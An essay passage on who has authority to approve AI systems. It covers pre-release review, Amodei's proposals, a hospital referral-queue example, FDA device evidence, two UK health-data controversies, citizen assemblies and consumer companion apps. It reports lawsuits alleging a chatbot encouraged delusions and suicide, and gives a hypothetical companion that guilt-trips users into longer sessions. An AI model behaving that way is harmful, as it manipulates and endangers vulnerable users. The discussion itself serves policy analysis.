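Not every risk to others justifies interference, or nobody would be allowed to drive to the shops or light a candle in a block of flats. Some losses shouldn't count at all. If a companion app leads a woman to spend less time with her friends, they lose something, but they had no claim on her evenings. If losses like these justified interference, a regulator could defend almost any paternalistic ban as protection for others.

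If the threshold for losses that do count is a probability, it should apply to the company's decision to sell and not to each use. A rule that ignored any activity with a one-in-a-million chance or less of hurting someone would ignore every customer's use in the example, even though the decision to sell leads to ten attacks. Probability can't be the whole test, though, because a large maker of kitchen knives can be almost certain that somebody will stab someone with one.

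Knives stay on sale partly because each stabbing harms few people, whereas one attack on a water system could harm thousands. So severity matters as well as probability, and the obvious way to combine them is to multiply. Then a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is as bad as ten certain deaths. People disagree about whether this is right, and testing the model won't settle it. Some would do more to prevent the catastrophe, because a society recovers from ten deaths much more easily than from 10,000.

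The timing of the review should depend partly on whether mistakes can be reversed. A hospital can correct some mistakes afterwards by having a recording deleted, but a woman can't withdraw an image once strangers have copied it. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't retrieve one that the public has downloaded, so the case for checking before release is stronger for downloadable models.

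Compensation is the fourth possible justification for imposing risk on people without their consent. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance, and pedestrians often benefit from cars themselves, so the risk that drivers impose is fairly easy to justify. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why we shouldn't allow any harm as long as the person responsible pays for it. Part of his answer was that people would live in fear of the harm, and paying the victims would do nothing for those who were frightened but never hurt. Nudification apps can cause this kind of fear, since women and girls may stop posting photographs of themselves even though nobody has misused one. Compensation also works only if the person responsible can be found and can pay, and usually neither is true of a foreign hacker.

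None of the four is enough alone, but together they sort the cases fairly well. If the harm is modest, reversible and easy to compensate, liability after the fact is usually enough. If it is severe, permanent and impossible to compensate, review should come before sale, even when the probability is low. Many AI systems will fall in between, and people can reasonably disagree about them.

### Review before release in the United States

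The US government has so far chosen voluntary review. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing.

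The order protects people who depend on vulnerable computer systems, partly by helping defenders. It directs agencies to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A ban on the model would remove this benefit to third parties. But the test covers only hacking, so it wouldn't identify a model that was dangerous because it helped people make biological weapons.

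The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the standards.

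Agencies design the scheme with developers, and the patients of a rural hospital have no part in it. They can't learn what level of danger triggers a review, because the test is secret. They also couldn't go to court if a developer skipped the review, because the order, like most executive orders, gives nobody a right to enforce it.

In July the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears", as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports. Weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's 5.6. Blocking models case by case may protect the public when officials spot a danger, but without published rules nobody can tell which dangers they will overlook.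 Krishnan's worry about delay is fair, but delay mainly burdens developers and their customers, while an attack could hurt people who are neither.

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants the system that Krishnan ruled out. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026, Hinton said that it costs a drug company around a billion dollars to persuade the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. He also said that the senators at a private briefing he had recently attended were already more worried than most.

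His proposal could protect the widest group of people, but drugs are an imperfect model for it. The FDA mainly considers the patients who take a medicine, whereas a hacking tool might work very well for its users and harm other people. Pesticides are a closer comparison because American law requires regulators to consider risks to people and the environment generally, not just to the farmer who buys the product. Consulting senators in a closed meeting gives the public a say only in the sense that it elected them.

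### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone further than Hinton in one respect, by outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of development. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the government or testers it licensed would look for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

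The comparison with drugs is weakest for people who were never asked. An unapproved pill in a laboratory endangers almost nobody outside it, but thieves could steal an unreleased model, or the model itself could cause damage. Even future customers would then be third parties, because they would not have bought anything yet. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules, which would preserve some chance of compensation.

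Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a similar accusation in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested in December that the companies might want rules that "block new competitors". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is wrong because nobody needs to capture rules that big business created. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse his company of this.

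It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies support regulation because it would hold back smaller competitors. If testing a model costs $50 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the test, while a company with $100 million would spend half. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. But a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still protect the public. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability would spare most small firms, and the government could pay to test newcomers' models. If the leading companies opposed such changes, that would be better evidence of regulatory capture than their support for regulation.

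Anthropic's conduct suggests why the people at risk shouldn't rely on voluntary restraint. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. The company may lengthen it. A firm that waited the full period alone would lose ground to its rivals, while most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers, so we should expect shorter waits without a law. OpenAI's leaders have also called for limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they don't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

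Amodei's outline covers more of the people at risk than the executive order does, but they had no more say in it. They could get a say if it became a bill. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. People could then press both Congress and their state legislature for protection. This wouldn't help people in other countries, whom an attack could reach just as easily but who can't vote for either.

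## What entitles a reviewer to decide for others

Congress could write AI rules that protect patients in other countries very well, and those patients could still ask why Congress gets to decide for them. The same question arises inside a single hospital. A committee may pick the best sepsis alert on the market, but Estlund would point out that being right doesn't give it the authority to decide for patients.

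Reviewers also have to make choices that their expertise doesn't settle. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort the letters in which family doctors refer patients to its skin clinic. The clinic receives 300 referrals a month. It can see 100 patients within two weeks, and the other 200 wait twelve weeks. If the software ranks patients by their risk of cancer, all the early appointments go to people with suspicious moles, and the clinic sees all ten of the month's melanomas early. If the hospital instead keeps 30 early appointments for people whose eczema stops them from sleeping or working, the clinic sees nine melanomas early and one late, but 30 people each avoid ten more weeks of severe eczema. The software may be equally accurate either way, and testing it can't show whether one late melanoma is worse than 300 weeks of severe eczema.

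### The unclaimed decision

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) addresses choices like this. Institutional approval is the set of regulatory, professional and organisational permissions that allow a hospital to use an AI system. Public authorization also requires that the hospital be able to justify its decision to the people subject to it, and that they be able to influence it beforehand and challenge it afterwards. On this view, an AI system can be safe, effective, lawful and approved without being publicly authorized.

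Liu and Liu call a choice "unclaimed" if it has serious consequences and nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it in public. At the skin clinic, the vendor may have trained its software to predict cancer because old records made cancer easy to identify. The hospital's committee checked accuracy and price, and the dermatologists see patients in the order on the screen. Everyone did their job, but nobody decided that people with eczema should wait. Another review wouldn't help if the new reviewer also checked only accuracy.

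Individual consent can't fill this gap, because a patient's place in the queue depends on how the software ranks everyone else. Liu and Liu distinguish three other ways people can have some control. Voice is influence over a system's purposes and rules, such as a say in how many early appointments to reserve for eczema. Contestability is the ability to challenge a particular decision and have somebody reconsider it. Exit is a practical way to avoid the AI system.

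Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A patient can refuse to let software record her consultation and still depend on software for her place in the queue. The right to appeal is a poor substitute for voice. If a woman with eczema appeals because she objects to the software's rule, a doctor may correctly tell her that the software applied the rule as intended.

Liu and Liu set three minimum conditions for any hospital AI system with serious consequences. The people it affects must be able to find out that the hospital uses it. They must have a say before the hospital fixes its purpose and rules. The hospital must also name in advance an event that can reopen the decision, and someone outside the team running the system who can demand a review when that event happens. For example, a patients' council might be able to demand a review if any group's average wait passed 16 weeks.

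### Testing the referral queue

Meeting these conditions shows only that the hospital followed a reasonable procedure. To examine the decision itself, Liu and Liu propose five questions:

1. Can the hospital defend the system's clinical or social purpose in public?
2. Who benefits, and who bears the burdens?
3. Does the system create, reduce or reproduce exclusion?
4. Do the people affected have a meaningful choice and a way to contest decisions?
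5. Does the authorization remain justified over time?

The skin clinic has a plausible purpose, to find dangerous disease sooner. Sorting letters faster is not enough by itself, so the hospital should compare the software with the nurses who used to sort them. It should also publish a short statement of what the software optimises and the trade-offs involved, including that patients with painful but harmless conditions will wait longer.

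The average wait would not show this burden at all. It is about 8.7 weeks however the software orders the letters, because the clinic sees the same number of people at the same times. The hospital therefore has to report waits by condition and by type of patient. It also needs to involve people who may never think AI affects them, including patients who move down the queue and the family doctors who refer them.

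Differences in how the letters are written could lead to exclusion. If the software gives more weight to detailed descriptions, it may rank people lower when their doctor writes briefly or when they describe their symptoms through an interpreter. The hospital could check this by having dermatologists grade a sample of patients without seeing the software's ranking, then comparing their grades with the ranking for different groups.

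Patients have little choice about whether software affects their appointments. A nurse could read the letter of a patient who objects to AI, but that patient would still compete for appointments with people the software had ranked. Liu and Liu accept that some systems have no practical alternative, but say the hospital must then explain why and provide safeguards. The clinic could tell each patient that software helped set her appointment date and give her a number to call if she wants a clinician to review it.

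The authorization could also lapse if circumstances or the system changed. If a nearby clinic closed and referrals doubled, a rule that reserved 70 early appointments for suspicious moles would leave far more cancers waiting. The vendor might release an update that ranked patients differently. Liu and Liu want hospitals to negotiate contracts that require vendors to give notice of such changes and, where possible, let hospitals return to an earlier version.

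Doing well on one question can't make up for failing another, so the software's accuracy wouldn't excuse the lack of an appeal. The imaginary hospital could probably keep its software, but a named body would have to hear from patients with both kinds of disease, decide how to divide the early appointments, and publish its reasons.

This would be excessive for a tool that corrects spelling. Liu and Liu would make governance stricter as the clinical consequences grow, as the system affects more people's access to care, as its effects become harder to reverse, and as patients have less real choice. The referral queue rates high on all four. The hospital can switch the software off, but it can't undo a late cancer diagnosis. For such systems, Liu and Liu propose giving representatives of those affected the formal power to demand reconsideration or pause the system. For minor tools that people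 can easily avoid, it would be enough for representatives to give advice and receive a reasoned reply.

### What the FDA's records show

This matters because the published record suggests that approval often doesn't give the public good reasons to accept a device. Liu and Liu cite a review of 1,012 summaries of AI devices that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024. The summaries scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for transparency about how the models worked and performed.

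Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 devices. They found a report of a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Forty-one of these studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them and then followed new patients, and another 12 were randomized. For 259 studies, more than half, the records didn't mention the design. For 218 devices, the records stated that there had been no clinical study.

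Most of these devices, including 97 per cent of those in Windecker and colleagues' study, reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Kim (2026) argues that this route, which Congress created with devices such as catheters in mind, doesn't suit neural networks. Equivalence is weak evidence if the earlier device was never tested on patients either, because each new device then has the same gap in its evidence.

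Few cleared AI medical devices have evidence that they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the others measured accuracy or something similar.

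More recent summaries are not clearly better. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked for evidence on six principles, including fairness and robustness, in 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025. They set aside 586 for having no relevant evidence and found none in another 128, so only about 35 per cent had evidence on even one principle. Among the remaining summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 to 33.5 per cent over the period, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 per cent.

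These figures don't show that the FDA reviewed the devices badly, because researchers counted what was public and the agency also sees documents it doesn't publish. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* warns that people can mistake poor transparency for weak testing. Even specialists find it hard to establish what evidence a company gave the agency, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that a summary left out. Some devices, such as software that only arranges a radiologist's list of scans, also don't need a clinical study.

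The figures also do not show that untested devices are dangerous. In Windecker and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 2.6 per cent of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8 per cent of those whose records stated that there was none. But two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the rest, so many recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI.

The gaps in the record matter more for public authorization than for safety. Unpublished evidence may be enough for the FDA to make a sound decision, but it can't help patients or hospitals judge that decision. Even a fuller record wouldn't determine how the skin clinic should divide its appointments.

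*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more favourable to the FDA. It rates the agency's regime as adequate for preventing domination, because patients and doctors keep some control through informed consent and clinical judgment, and the agency can withdraw a device. This is convincing for software that suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor can question and a patient can refuse to act on, but less convincing for a system that decides who sees the doctor first.

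### Two health-data schemes that went wrong

In 2012 the British Parliament passed a law that let a new public body collect identifiable patient records from family doctors in England. NHS England, which runs the health service there, used the law to launch care.data, a scheme to gather records every month for planning and research. Doctors had to send a patient's data unless the patient opted out.

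NHS England sent leaflets about a scheme to share patient records to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) report in *The social licence for research* that the leaflets looked like junk mail because they were addressed to households, and that they contained no opt-out form. The leaflets described the benefits of sharing records but not the risks, although NHS England acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients. They also left unclear who would see the data and on what terms. Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the scheme for six months in February 2014.

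Carter and colleagues explain the failure with the idea of a social licence, which is society's tolerance of an activity beyond what the law requires. People often agree to medical research when someone they trust asks them about a particular study. The officials seem to have assumed that the same goodwill would extend to an open-ended scheme whose aims included economic growth. The scheme also required family doctors to pass on information that patients expected them to keep secret.

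The people running care.data didn't give patients the facts they needed to judge it. That was a clearer fault than the scheme's unpopularity, since neither public anger nor popularity proves whether a scheme is justified, and it would have been a failure even if nobody had complained.

The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave patients even less information. In 2015 its doctors approached DeepMind, Google's AI company, about software to help detect acute kidney injury. That November the hospitals began sending DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, covering more than five years of admissions (Powles and Hodson, 2017, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*). They neither asked for these patients' consent nor notified them. When DeepMind announced the project in February 2016, it didn't mention the scale of the data, which the public learned about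 from *New Scientist* in April.

The hospitals argued that DeepMind was providing direct care, for which British rules don't require explicit consent. That was plausible for patients whom doctors were monitoring for kidney injury. But the hospitals themselves said the condition affects "more than one in six" in-patients, and the records included people who had never had a blood test and people who had died. The contract also allowed DeepMind to develop tools for many other conditions, though the company insisted publicly that it was only building a kidney app.

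In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken it. Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017) reproduces the finding that the hospitals had not adequately informed patients. Inside Privacy notes that nobody had assessed the project's effects on privacy before it began. The Royal Free was not fined, and the app could keep using the data, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. An independent audit later concluded that the Royal Free and DeepMind had not acted unlawfully, as *The Ethical Digital Surgeon* reports.

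Even if the audit was right about the law, the hospitals had decided for 1.6 million people without telling them. The Royal Free also had an interest in the outcome, since a memorandum it signed with DeepMind listed "reputational gain" among its reasons for the partnership. DeepMind mainly wanted data for machine-learning research. An institution that stands to gain from a partnership is badly placed to decide, alone and in private, that its patients should be part of it.

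With visibility, both disputes would have arisen while the institutions could still change their plans. At the Royal Free, no outsider had a formal way to demand a review, so it took a journalist to prompt one, five months after the record transfers began. But Liu and Liu acknowledge that neither case tests their proposals. Both were mainly disputes about data, and DeepMind said its kidney app didn't use AI.

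### Who else could authorize AI systems

Voters can remove legislators, which gives an elected legislature a claim to decide for others that experts lack. But care.data failed even though Parliament had approved it. The law created the power to collect records but left the important details to officials. Voters also choose a government on many issues at once, so we can learn almost nothing from an election about who they think should see medical records. Legislatures can also be partial. The government hoped that care.data would make England the leading place for health research, so it was promoting the scheme it was supposed to oversee. Legislatures are better suited to deciding who may review AI systems, what those reviewers must publish and how people can appeal.

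A randomly chosen group of citizens could consider one decision in much more detail. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" to decide how companies may use personal data. A regulator would invite thousands of people and draw a representative panel by lottery from those who volunteered. The members would hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, then accept a use of data, reject it or accept it with conditions. A panel would make a recommendation only if at least 75 per cent of its members agreed. A new panel would reconsider the question when the technology or the law changed.

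Kyi and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary assemblies. One lets websites use visitors' data to improve their design, but not to run advertising experiments. The other refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on photographs that people had already uploaded. These examples show how an assembly might work, but they aren't evidence of what real people would decide, because the researchers invented the outcomes.

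"Consent" is also the wrong word for an assembly's decision, because someone who never attended has not given permission, however representative the panel was. An assembly gives people a voice, and its decision can reasonably set a default that individuals could decline. Kyi and colleagues want individuals to have that option, but it isn't possible for a shared queue.

A small panel can easily miss a minority. If 2 per cent of the population would suffer badly from a system, a panel of 18 people chosen at random has a 70 per cent chance of including none of them. With 100 members the chance falls to 13 per cent, but the two or so members likely to come from that minority can't block a decision that needs a 75 per cent majority. Organisers can reserve places for groups at risk, but only for those they already know about.

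Kyi and colleagues want a neutral organiser because they recognise that companies would try to influence assemblies. The organiser would need to control the wording of the question and the choice of experts. It would also need to limit how often a company can resubmit the same request, or a rejected company could keep asking until it found a sympathetic panel.

Independent certifiers are good at finding out whether a system works. Liu and Liu think laboratories that test health AI can supply essential evidence but can't settle whether its purpose and trade-offs are justified. A certifier's independence depends partly on who pays it. If developers choose which laboratory tests their products, a laboratory that fails too many will lose customers. If a developer can submit a bad product to three laboratories, each with a 20 per cent chance of passing it by mistake, the chance that at least one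 passes it is 49 per cent. A regulator could prevent this by assigning laboratories at random, charging developers a fixed fee and publishing every failure.

A company's own review board usually has the best information. It can examine a system before outsiders know it exists, and ask engineers to change it. But the company appoints and pays the members, decides what they see, and can overrule them. Even an honest board may spend its time on the questions that management cares about. Trials of cleared AI devices may likewise have focused on questions that mattered to their sponsors, since industry sponsored 32 of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

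A company's review board would be more credible and a better safeguard if its members had fixed terms, could delay a launch and could publish their disagreements, and if somebody outside the company could require it to meet. But the company would still be authorising itself, and outsiders would have only as much control over the decision as the company chose to give them.

Hospital committees have a weaker version of the same conflict. They don't sell the software, but they may want to save money or please a prestigious partner. They may also rely too much on each other's decisions. More than half of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model. In an evaluation that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Wide adoption is weak evidence that a product works if many hospitals bought it because others had.

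The skin clinic could use more than one of these bodies. A laboratory could measure the software's accuracy, a panel of patients could advise on how to divide the appointments, and a law could require the hospital to publish its reasons. The hospital would still have to answer for the result. Otherwise each body could blame the others, and again no one would be responsible for the decision.

### Fatigue, rights, untested ideas and delay

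People who are too tired to answer consent requests may also be too tired to sit on panels. Liu and Liu acknowledge this risk and suggest reusing earlier consultations where the circumstances are similar. Panels still use attention far more efficiently than individual consent does. Liu and Liu cite two British citizens' juries on health AI, each with 18 members who met for five days, or 90 days of people's time per jury. Asking 500,000 patients to spend two minutes each on a consent form would take over 2,000 working days and produce much less thought. Even so, a hospital with 40 AI tools couldn't hold a jury on each, so it should save juries for systems like the referral queue. Smaller clinics could ask a patient group they already have.

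Fatigue is also less of a problem for a panel than for a person giving individual consent. If someone is tired, a careless click may not count as permission, and nobody else can give it for them. A tired panel member can hand over to someone else, because the panel has to represent a range of views but doesn't need any particular member.

A more basic objection is that a majority can't give away an individual's rights. Suppose 95 members of a 100-member panel approve of software that records consultations. A patient can still refuse to be recorded, because whether to confide in a machine is her decision. The panel can decide only matters that no single patient has the right to control, such as the order of a queue. Even there, Liu and Liu hold that majority support can't waive safety obligations or protection against discrimination. People who lose the vote are also owed reasons, and the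 majority's preference is a poor reason to give someone with severe eczema.

Liu and Liu concede that nobody has tested their framework. It might change nothing, or it might mostly help large hospitals and established vendors, which can afford the paperwork. They suggest studying it with measures such as the share of important AI systems that meet all three minimum conditions. A hospital could score 100 per cent on that measure even if its panel never changed a decision. A better study would compare hospitals that consult patients early with similar ones that don't, and count how often purposes, thresholds or safeguards changed as a result.

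Until then, the case for visibility is stronger than the case for the framework's more expensive parts. Publishing a list of AI systems and the people responsible for them online costs little and makes the other forms of challenge possible.

Delay is the most serious practical drawback of consulting patients. If a sepsis alert would save two lives a month, six months of consultation would lead to twelve preventable deaths, and the panel would include none of the people who died. But a hospital can consult patients without adding any delay if it does so while testing the alert silently, before nurses see its predictions. If the alert can easily be switched off, the hospital can also start using it under a temporary authorization that expires unless renewed. A longer wait is easier to defend when a mistake would be permanent, as it would have been for patients whose records had already left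 the hospital.

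## Consumer AI: chatbots, companions and agents

Someone who downloads a companion app deals only with the company that sells it. A hospital, by contrast, can consult its patients about a sepsis alert because it knows who they are, and they know whom to complain to.

People choose their own companion apps and can delete them without affecting anybody else. A hospital can use an AI system without asking each patient when patients' values hardly bear on the decision, or when one patient's refusal would burden the rest. Neither reason applies to companion apps, so no institution needs to choose one for them. For most consumer AI, the question is which products companies may offer and with what safeguards.

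Choosing to use an AI app protects the user less than choosing surgery protects a patient. A surgeon knows the patient's history and can see if she is getting worse, but nobody does this for the user of an app. A hospital can refuse to buy software until the seller hands over its test results, while an individual usually has to trust a seller who earns money if she does.

The product also changes after she has chosen it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists parts of a generative AI system that can change after release, including the underlying model, the prompts and the guardrails. The app's maker may not control all of them, since many apps run on another company's model. Suppose a company updates its app every month, and each update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault. Even if a reviewer had found the original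 app perfect, the chance of at least one faulty update within a year would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. She agreed to use the app before any of these updates. A company that replaces a companion's personality overnight has reason to ask for consent again, as does a biobank that changes its rules.

### Who vets consumer AI now

Companies do most of the vetting of their own products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes "safety cases", meaning evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Any self-review involves a conflict of interest, and a process built around the dangers of very capable models may also overlook a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking late into the night.

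The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, including AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. Stricter duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to a list of "high-risk" uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, companies will assess many of these systems themselves, and ordinary companion apps are not on the high-risk list.

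Individual US states have moved first. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be children that the companion is not human. In an assessment summarised by the Greenwall Foundation, a bioethics research funder, Cohen and Julian De Freitas call the law "a foundation, not a finish line" and want its safeguards to rest on evidence. The reminder, for example, needs testing because a twelve-year-old may know that her companion is a program and still be unable to stop using it. Illinois goes further on therapy, forbidding companies to offer it through AI without a licensed professional.

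The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, and general chatbots currently do not. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces open-ended text or images.

Courts do some of the reviewing after a product is released. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The allegations may turn out to be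 wrong, or the chatbot may not have caused the harm. If the allegations are right, the lawsuits will give companies a reason to be more careful, but they cannot prevent the harm already done to the people in the complaints.

### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither a rule nor draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be years away. The FDA paper still offers a way to decide how strictly to vet an AI system, and this approach also works outside medicine.

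The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four positions, each with a counterpart in consumer AI:

| What the function does | Medical example | Consumer counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Scores the risk of a future heart problem | A chatbot explains how mortgages work |
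| Directs an action | Strongly recommends emergency care | A chatbot urges someone to remortgage her house |
| Acts under supervision | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to approve | An agent fills in the application for her to check |
| Acts alone | Prescribes a drug | An agent submits the application itself |

The risk of medical AI depends on more than how independently it acts. In Crowell & Moring's example, software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Software that only gives advice can also be risky. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites examples from the FDA paper in which advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks as low risk and advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to hospital ranks as high risk. Adding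 "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower a recommendation's ranking. Functions that patients use directly may rank higher, because patients often can't tell when the output is wrong.

The FDA would have companies test the finished product, not just the model inside it, first with something like a doctor's board exams and then in conditions closer to supervised practice. The agency also asks whether it could accept less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, which would suit products that change every month. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before and has been reluctant to make it. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do all this.

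The FDA's two axes measure the harm from wrong outputs, but a companion app could make someone dependent on it through many kind replies that contain nothing false. The axes also leave out whether people can refuse. Mello, Char and Xu propose a test for hospitals that does account for this, since it covers patients' agency as well as risk. The FDA's axes can therefore help a reviewer decide how closely to examine a product, but not whether to leave the choice to the user.

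### A general chatbot

A reviewer can't approve every use of a general chatbot and doesn't need to. Users can judge for themselves whether it has written a good birthday poem, for example, and a bad one wastes only a minute.

Users can't tell how a chatbot would behave in a crisis they have never had. Reviewers should therefore test how it responds to someone who mentions suicide and whether it recognises a medical emergency, and should repeat the tests after major updates. They should also check that it doesn't claim to be a therapist. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots make this claim. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of users of large language models had used one for their mental health.

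Some of these tests involve a value judgement. Suppose 1,000 people ask about chest pain, and 20 of them are having heart attacks. One version of the chatbot sends all 1,000 to hospital, and another sends 200, including 19 of the 20. The first catches one more heart attack but sends 800 more people to emergency departments, where they make other patients wait. The FDA paper treats sending too many people as a harm too. A reviewer can measure both error rates, but somebody still has to say publicly which balance is acceptable.

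A company can avoid FDA oversight partly by being careful about what it says its product is for. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. He is right that marketing is a poor trigger for oversight, and actual use would be a better one. For example, a company whose chatbot answers a million health questions a month could be required to pass a test of only its health answers.

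### A companion app for adults

Few choices depend more on personal preference than whether to have an artificial friend, what it should be like and how much time to spend with it. According to the Greenwall Foundation's summary of their article, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Nicholas Peoples see possible therapeutic benefits in AI that simulates companionship, along with risks of emotional dependency, reinforced delusions and encouragement of self-harm. No reviewer can predict which of these a particular user will experience, but the user can at least notice whether they feel better.

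Reviewers should look instead at how the app keeps him using it. When he types "good night", one app might wish him good night, while another might tell him that it will be lonely without him, because the company has found that this adds eleven minutes to the average session. The second company is interfering with the choice that is supposed to justify selling him the app, so a rule against such messages protects his autonomy. But a rule limiting everybody to an hour a day would be hard paternalism towards users who know what they are doing.

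Some users may enjoy a companion that begs them to stay, as part of the fiction. The company can offer this as a setting that is off by default, which leaves the choice to the user.

Leaving a companion can be harder than leaving other apps. If a music service gets worse, its customers can hear the same songs elsewhere. A companion that stores three years of conversations exists only on the company's computers, so the company can double the price or change the personality, and the user must accept it or lose the companion. In republican political theory, that is arbitrary power even if the company never abuses it. A reviewer could require companies to give notice of major changes and let users keep the old version for a few months. This would give users some time to decide, though a small company may be unable to keep running a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

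### A companion app for children

Many children and young adults already use these products. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In the United States, Common Sense Media found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026) reports. That figure includes both children who used a chatbot once with a parent and children who confide in one every night.

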